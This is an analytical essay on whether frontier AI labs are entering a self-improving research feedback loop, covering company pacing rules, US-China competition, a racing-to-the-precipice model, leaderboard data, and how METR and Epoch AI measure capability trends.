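Anthropic has also adopted a rule about the feedback loop. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. A company that regarded its models as ordinary products would have no reason to keep them from its own engineers. In Ord's terms, the rule sets a minimum generation time of 14 days, which is low. If Anthropic produced a new model every three months and could do nothing useful while it waited, the rule would lengthen each generation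 by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would roughly double it. In practice, the previous model can keep working during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

### Warnings and a share sale

Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had set out the reasons for such measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR later found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which gives this some support. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits, and that these governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something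 goes seriously wrong.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He insists this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone builds unsafe AI, but he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top. That is harsher than Amodei's own description, but it follows from what he concedes, since a company that needs to lead for the sake of safety will often behave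 like one that wants a singularity.

Some readers suspected that the September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Alberto Romero mentioned this view in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but chose to take Amodei at his word. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft prospectus. The suspicion is reasonable, because if AI has begun to improve itself at Anthropic, the company owns something enormously valuable, and a warning can convey this to investors better than a boast. The sale, on 19 November, raised $81.3 billion, the most in history.

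If the sale had been his only motive, Amodei would have had less reason to repeat the warning afterwards. He published the second essay eleven days after the listing, and it went further than the first, adding the delay, the waiting period and an outline of laws that would make such limits compulsory. This is the best evidence that he means what he says, but it isn't conclusive, because a listed company still has reason to support its share price. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their issue price of $83 the week before, but on the morning of the announcement they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence about causes, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster, so it may have hurt Anthropic's owners less than its researchers.

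Companies may also want rules that bind their rivals. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and for companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing certain levels of capability. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to be able to block training. Until somebody sets a limit, a company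 can promise to respect it without changing what it does, so Altman's statement is weaker evidence of restraint than OpenAI's September pause.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they want many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". It would be odd for a company to expect this if it thought it was about to set off runaway AI progress and leave its rivals behind, but a company might also say it to avoid the attention of competition authorities.

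The plans, staffing and internal rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together provide strong evidence that the companies are trying to automate AI research. The evidence that they want the process to accelerate out of control is much weaker, and since September two of the three have asked for limits on it.

### What the two governments want

President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown and, as Romero reports, said that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run *Global Times* attacked the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump and the newspaper both treat AI as a contest between nations, but neither specifies what the winner would gain.

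*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Many of its measures would make it easier to build data centres and power plants, encourage businesses and government agencies to use AI, and help companies export American chips and models to allies. A government that expected only steadily better language models could have adopted nearly all of these measures.

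By September 2026 the vocabulary had changed, and Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei notes that it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. A government convinced that an intelligence explosion was close would probably want more control. Some legislators do want more, and the iXBT article mentions that Congressman Ro Khanna has announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

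The United States and China also agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. According to Reuters, Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The different names match a difference in policy, though they prove little by themselves.

China's main AI programme, "AI Plus", sets targets for how widely people use AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in August 2025 with the goal that AI devices and agents reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The programme covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and has no comparable target for general intelligence. The targets are loosely defined, since a factory with one chatbot and a factory that AI largely runs might both count as users. They still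 matter because officials who have to report on adoption will work to increase it.

### Is China racing for general intelligence?

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He thought that automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, so a small lead could become a decisive military advantage. He expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood this, by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American models and methods.

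In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see similar stakes, but they expect that if one state came close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project first. An American crash programme meant to make such an attack impossible would therefore provoke one.

Both works reason from what superintelligence would be worth to a state. That explains why governments would race if they believed in an intelligence explosion, but it isn't evidence that China's leaders believe in one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little sign of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could start one. The adoption targets in AI Plus support his view.

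American companies have reason to keep arguing that China could overtake them, because it gives them an answer to anyone who asks them to stop. Amodei uses the argument more carefully than most. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants any slowdown to be accompanied by restrictions on advanced chip sales to China, so that it cannot overtake the US. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and Romero also places China far behind. If they are right, fear of China is a poor reason for American companies to refuse a delay of a few months.

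The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them through the whole economy, which took decades. He considers China weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it, and AI Plus looks like an attempt to correct that weakness. But his argument depends on AI resembling electricity, which cannot do research. If AI research became self-sustaining, an early lead could be worth far more than in his historical cases.

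Chinese companies don't fit neatly into either account. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan to computing infrastructure over three years, and Wu was speaking to people who might rent it, so the doubts about Altman's pitches apply to him too. Even so, these are the same ambitions that OpenAI and Google have, while China's government sets targets for something else. If Beijing concentrated the country's scarce advanced chips in a few frontier laboratories, at the expense of the industries in AI Plus, that would be the clearest sign that the government had come to share the companies' ambitions.

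## Whether a lead in the race grows or is copied

The runaway reading predicts that the leading company will pull away, because its better AI speeds up its own research. The scaling reading predicts that rivals will keep up by buying the same inputs and learning the same methods. Outsiders can test these predictions because the scores of released models are public.

Whether a lead grows can depend on whether it is measured in points or in months. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and both improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the industry's recent pace. The follower is 7 points behind. Now suppose that a company's pace doubles once its AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and gains 14 points in the next six months, while the follower gains 7. When the follower reaches the same level, it is 14 points behind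 but still only six months behind. Feedback inside each company therefore widens the gap in points even if the lag in months stays the same. The lag would also grow if the leader used its better product to win more customers and buy more chips than its rivals.

### A race for a single prize

Companies' beliefs about leads also affect how much risk they take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as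 a disaster.

Suppose two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 know each other's strength, and e is 1. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be −0.1, and the rival could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8. That would give the rival almost an 80% chance of success, compared with nothing if it lost. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety, and the two teams keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety is down to 0.2. The leader's score is then 0.7, which the rival could match only by dropping all precautions and making a disaster certain. The leader therefore wins, but its low safety leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

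The incentive changes if the loser can still earn something, as in a market with room for several companies. A lower e can represent this. Suppose a successful winner leaves the loser half as well off as itself, so e is 0.5. Once the leader's safety is 0.4, the rival can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting it win. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would also give it an expected 0.2, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

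| Loser's payoff if the winner succeeds | e | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Half the winner's | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Three-quarters of the winner's | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Four-fifths of the winner's | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information can also increase the danger. With two teams, the chance drops from 67% to 50% if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. On this account, public rankings such as the ECI may increase the pressure on companies by showing them how close their rivals are.

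The model takes each team's capability as given, so we can't use it to predict whether a lead would grow. It also assumes that everyone loses everything in a disaster, whereas a faulty product mainly hurts its maker and customers. But it shows why a company that expects a runaway has more reason to take fewer safety precautions than one that expects a crowded market, even if the runaway never comes.

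### How often the lead changes hands

So far the market has been crowded. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. They held the top place for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4's own lead of almost a year came at a time when language models were of little use to AI researchers. If the leader's AI had been giving it a growing advantage in research, the long leads should have come later. (OpenAI also had fewer serious competitors in 2023, which may explain GPT-4's long lead.)

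The seven-week figure overstates how often the lead passes between companies, because a company often replaces its own leading model. In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, only nine of 17 changes of top model moved the lead to another company. OpenAI held the lead for roughly 670 of the 915 days from 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026, including an unbroken seven months in 2025. A company's median stay at the top was 12 weeks.

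OpenAI's lead was fairly durable, but it did not keep growing. Its best model was 7.5 points ahead of the best rival when o1 came out in December 2024, 3.1 points ahead with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 5.8 points ahead with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took first place in June and still led by 0.8 points on 1 September. That lead is too small to mean much, since an earlier edition of the index, calculated from slightly different data, had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

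The same scores show how far each company moved in nine months.

| Company | Best score, end of November 2025 | Best score, 1 September 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI | 150.3 | 161.7 | 11.4 |
| Moonshot (China) | 146.1 | 157.3 | 11.2 |
| Google | 153.1 | 157.1 | 4.1 |
| Alibaba (China) | 144.8 | 156.4 | 11.7 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 145.0 | 155.2 | 10.2 |
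| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 |

Anthropic gained hardly more than Alibaba or Moonshot, and Meta cut its gap with the leader from 20 points to about 7. Google gained least, partly because it started in first place and did not release its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public until October. Most of the companies below the leading laboratories kept up, though they should have lost ground if AI had been giving the leaders a large private advantage.

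The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) provides newer results from a different index. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered that index in second place, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored only slightly higher than the previous Gemini 4 model, Carbon, while costing about 17% less per task. Neither result suggests that OpenAI or Google was pulling far ahead of competitors with its public models.

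### Open and Chinese models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder test because many come from Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. The reported lag is shorter because Epoch AI used a generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up with an older leader. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

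Under the generous rule the lag had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the closed models seemed to be pulling away slightly. In the September edition of the scores, the gap was almost 11 points by late May 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which cut the gap to about 5 points. Kimi K3 scored higher than the best closed model of February but lower than the best one of March, which put it a little over four months behind. No open model in the data had overtaken Kimi K3 by 1 September, and by then the lag had grown to six months. The gap fluctuates so much that a few months of widening are weak evidence of a runaway lead.

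Kimi K3 was also the best Chinese model in those scores. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. Every model at the frontier in that period was American, and so were the record-setting models since then. If the scaling reading is right, companies with less compute should lag by roughly that much. A lag of several months is hard to reconcile with a powerful feedback loop confined to the American laboratories, unless the Chinese companies can copy what the loop produces.

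These scores may understate the true gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

### What a short lead could hide

Copying is the most serious problem for the test. Suppose a feedback loop doubles the leader's pace from 14 to 28 points a year, but rivals match its advances after three months instead of six. Rivals will be 7 points behind in both cases, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether the leader's pace has doubled.

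Methods can spread when researchers change employers, publish papers or talk to friends. A rival can also train its model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters against distillation and for dangerous subjects, and when a filter is triggered, an older model answers instead. Anthropic says this affects fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis found it in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly science questions. Both figures cover all the filters together, so we can't infer much from them about how much copying goes on.

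Copying explains how a follower stays close, but it is a weaker explanation of how a follower takes the lead. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, and a company that did nothing else would have trouble surpassing the model it copied. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all overtaken one another, so each must be able to make advances of its own. A feedback loop could still be operating in all three at once, with each company's AI speeding up its research by a similar amount. The lead would then change hands as often as it would without feedback, even though all three were speeding up.

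Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Discussing METR's study of Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a steady pace with a single step up at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models included. Anthropic could therefore be further ahead than its 0.8-point lead in September suggested. But OpenAI and Google have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies knows the real gaps.

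A loop that had only just begun might not show up even in complete data. If one company's pace doubled while a rival continued at 14 points a year, the company would gain 3.5 points on the rival in three months. The 90% uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5's score is more than 6 points wide, so the difference would take about half a year to be distinguishable from noise.

A company can leap ahead without starting a runaway. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether a runaway had begun at Anthropic. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos appeared to bring six months of progress in two, while outside estimates put it roughly on the ECI's existing trend. Todd thought it more likely that Anthropic had been behind and caught up, or had done one unusually large training run, than that AI had tripled the pace of its research. Mythos cost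 about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large, and a company can't repeat such a jump every few months. METR's later findings make some feedback at Anthropic more likely than it seemed then, but catching up or an unusually large training run could also explain the next company's leap.

### What would tell the readings apart in 2027

Copying can keep a lead small, so the test for 2027 has to combine the size of the lead with the frontier's pace. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, passes through 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a new record-setting model. The frontier would reach about 184 by the end of 2027 if it kept to that line, or about 198 if its pace doubled in January.

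| | Gaps between companies stay about the same | The leader's gap keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier stays near the trend | Scaling, with rivals buying similar inputs | Rivals have run short of money or chips, or have stumbled |
| Frontier rises well above the trend | A loop that all the leaders share, or a jump in everyone's inputs or methods | A loop inside one company, if its inputs have not grown faster than its rivals' |

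The bottom right-hand outcome would be the best public evidence for a runaway, especially if it lasted through three or four releases and the leader's compute grew no faster than before. A gap that widened for a few releases and then stopped growing would fit the levelling-off reading. If everyone sped up together, the rankings would help little, and observers would have to find out whether the extra progress came from more compute, a new training method, or AI research done by AI.

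Revenue complicates this, because a company can turn a commercial lead into more chips. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and asked whether Anthropic would slow to OpenAI's rate once it had caught up. If it doesn't, Anthropic could pull ahead in 2027 by outspending its rivals, and its lead would then come from the revenue loop rather than the software loop.

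Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run until January 2027 will also distort the comparison. If OpenAI or Google passes Anthropic in the spring, the delay alone might be the reason. Release dates increasingly depend on safety decisions as well as research progress, so it would help if companies told outside evaluators when each model was first ready for internal use and how much compute went into it.

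## What capability measurements show

Measuring whether progress at the AI frontier is speeding up requires a scale that outlasts individual tests. Models soon reach top marks on each new benchmark. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. METR gets around this by rating tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them.

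### From working hours to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

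chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also uses the curve to find the 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes k about 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curve predicts success on 80% of two-hour tasks, 64% of five-hour tasks and 36% of twenty-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about three minutes or less, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

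A ten-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the model can do. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for ten hours, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing each ten-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore predicts difficulty reasonably well on average but poorly for any single task. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty, although he praises the care that went into the tasks.

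Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR expects these times to be too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. If specialists need a fifth of the time on every task, a ten-hour horizon becomes a two-hour horizon, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious, because it would change the growth rate. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long ones and estimated the rest.

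The next table combines figures from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and METR.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
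| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours or more | Outside the reliable range |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold, doubling every 4.7 months. But uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon alone means the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

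Harder tasks are expensive to make. If METR timed three people on each of 20 tasks that take a working month, it would have to pay for 9,600 hours of skilled work, or almost five years of one person's time. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

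### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The ECI rests on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a is 1 and model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. A's ability is then two units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and level with that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units harder. If model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, it is one unit above A. B should score about 95% on the easy benchmark, even though nobody has tried it there. A computer fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, and Epoch AI stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130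 and GPT-5 at 150.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Epoch AI's trend line, which rises 14 points a year, was at about 165 when Astra came out. Astra was about one point above the line, which is well within the error, so the best public models had not clearly departed from the trend.

A single capability index can hide differences that matter for AI research. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A model could score higher on the overall index because it is better at mathematics, while adding little to a laboratory's ability to write and test its next model.

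The two scales show a fairly similar pace. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public attempt to find out whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems.

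| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | The level and the pace both changed when reasoning models arrived |
| Line that may bend once | The pace changed at a date that the data pick out |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace keeps rising, but more and more gently |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
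| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | The measure becomes infinite at a finite date |

Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means the horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means it is growing much faster than exponentially.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, compared its predictions with later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, changed which curve performed best. It counted any curve that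 came first in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers.

The choice of data can also affect the result. If companies release models more often, for example, a list of releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, with the main numbered releases of three companies, and with two daily series. Its main conclusions held in each case.

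Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three measures, a pair of separate lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Capability jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For individual measures, several steepening curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. METR had earlier found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential described the time horizon much better than a hyperbola, but those data included only the first few months of reasoning models.

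WeirdML V2 was the exception, with results best fitted by a single straight line. Models taking this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the acceleration is limited to the kinds of work that companies trained for. If AI had made research as a whole more productive, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated too. This evidence is weak because Epoch AI had only about one year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change in the trend reliably.

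### Three curves through the same points

The study could not distinguish among the steepening curves because they hardly differ over a short period. Suppose an index stands at 130, reaches 140 after one year and 158 after two. A line that bends after the first year fits these values if it rises by 10 points in that year and 18 in every later year. With t in years, the exponential 117.5 + 12.5 × 1.8^t and the hyperbola 95 + 157.5/(4.5 − t) pass through the same three points.

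| Years from the start | Single bend | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 135 | 134.3 | 134.4 |
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 149 | 147.7 | 147.5 |
| 2 | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| 2.5 | 167 | 171.8 | 173.8 |
| 3 | 176 | 190.4 | 200 |
| 4 | 194 | 248.7 | 410 |

At each of the dates in the first two years, the curves are within 1.5 points of each other, much less than the uncertainty in one model's ECI score. Half a year later, the bend is about five to seven points below the others, and careful measurement might begin to rule it out. The exponential and the hyperbola take another half year to get ten points apart. Yet they describe very different futures, since the hyperbola becomes infinite after four and a half years.

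A new training method would produce a bend, while a self-sustaining loop would produce something like the hyperbola, at least until it met a limit. Two years of data aren't enough to tell the two curves apart. By the time there is enough data, capabilities on the faster curve will already have advanced by several years' worth of ordinary progress.

### The readings of 2026

The best public evidence of a new acceleration in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about one hour. Todd predicted six hours for Mythos from its score on Anthropic's own index, and said it was key to watch whether METR confirmed this. Naam gives the measured value as four hours, which is below Todd's prediction but still two doublings in about two months. The trend would have taken about eight months. Four hours is also well within the range that METR has enough tasks to measure.

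The 50% figures from that spring are less convincing. Opus 4.6 was above the trend at 50% but roughly on it at 80%, and its 50% horizon was twelve times as long as its 80% horizon, instead of the usual five. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure, and cited METR staff who thought the same.

The jump hardly shows on the ECI. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 or slightly less, and the trend line was near 160. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and work with tools, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the ECI. Astra's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering fit that explanation. If Todd is right, Mythos was a jump in the skills most needed for AI research but an ordinary step in general ability.

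Even a lasting upward curve in time horizons could have a cause other than AI doing research. Todd mentions a common argument that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks could apply the same skills over several months, so horizons should lengthen faster and faster. One of his readers replied that a junior programmer who can build a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a project of a million lines. That is a good point about people, but we don't know whether AI skills have the same gaps.

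The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that models were ahead of its earlier trend on cyber tasks. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that during testing, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's browser. The flaws are better evidence than the perfect score, because a test can't show how much better the next model is once one gets everything right.

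Models quickly saturated two other difficult tests. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for Astra in September 2026. (Epoch AI corrected the set in between, so the two scores aren't from exactly the same test.) But a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved while ability rises at a steady rate. In the formula above, if ability grows by one unit every two months, the score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% within a year. Getting from 5% to 98% takes 6.8 units, or about 14 months at that rate, which matches the time between the two FrontierMath scores.

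ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions, follows a similar pattern at a faster pace. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, measured 0.5% for the best model at its release in March 2026, 30% for Claude Opus 5 in late July and 62.7% for Astra in early September. In percentage points, progress was much faster in the second period than in the first. The odds, meaning the ratio of success to failure, grew roughly threefold a month in both periods. This calculation simplifies by treating the score as a success rate, and the first figure is so small that it is very uncertain. Still, the scores show rapid progress, though they don't establish that it was speeding up.

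A model's score also depends on its harness. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a custom harness that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, which ARC Prize's standard test does not allow. This added 37 points, more than Opus 5's total score six weeks earlier. The standard score is the right one for comparing companies, but the higher score may be a better guide to what OpenAI can do with the model internally, since its researchers can use any harness. A trend has to use the same kind of score throughout, or a change in the test will look like a gain in ability.

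### Work that a computer can't mark

Most of these measures are seriously limited because they only include tasks whose answers a computer can check. Witkin notes, citing METR's own list, that METR's original tasks also involve no other people or agents, rarely require a model to use a limited resource sparingly and rarely penalise a mistake. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Epoch AI warns of the same limitation in its three accelerating measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics.

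METR's November 2026 results include a direct test of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own work, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the outcome. This weakness could matter more for AI research than any coding score, because choosing experiments takes judgement. But tests of judgement are too new to show a trend or whether the weakness will last.

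Naam thinks the time horizon is a badly misleading guide to how well AI does research. From figures Google and OpenAI published about their own work, he concludes that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from METR's timings, since a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. A tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which messier work could plausibly explain.

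Whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These two values are very rough because they lie far below the range of the data, but Naam also finds that progress at 80% has been slow.

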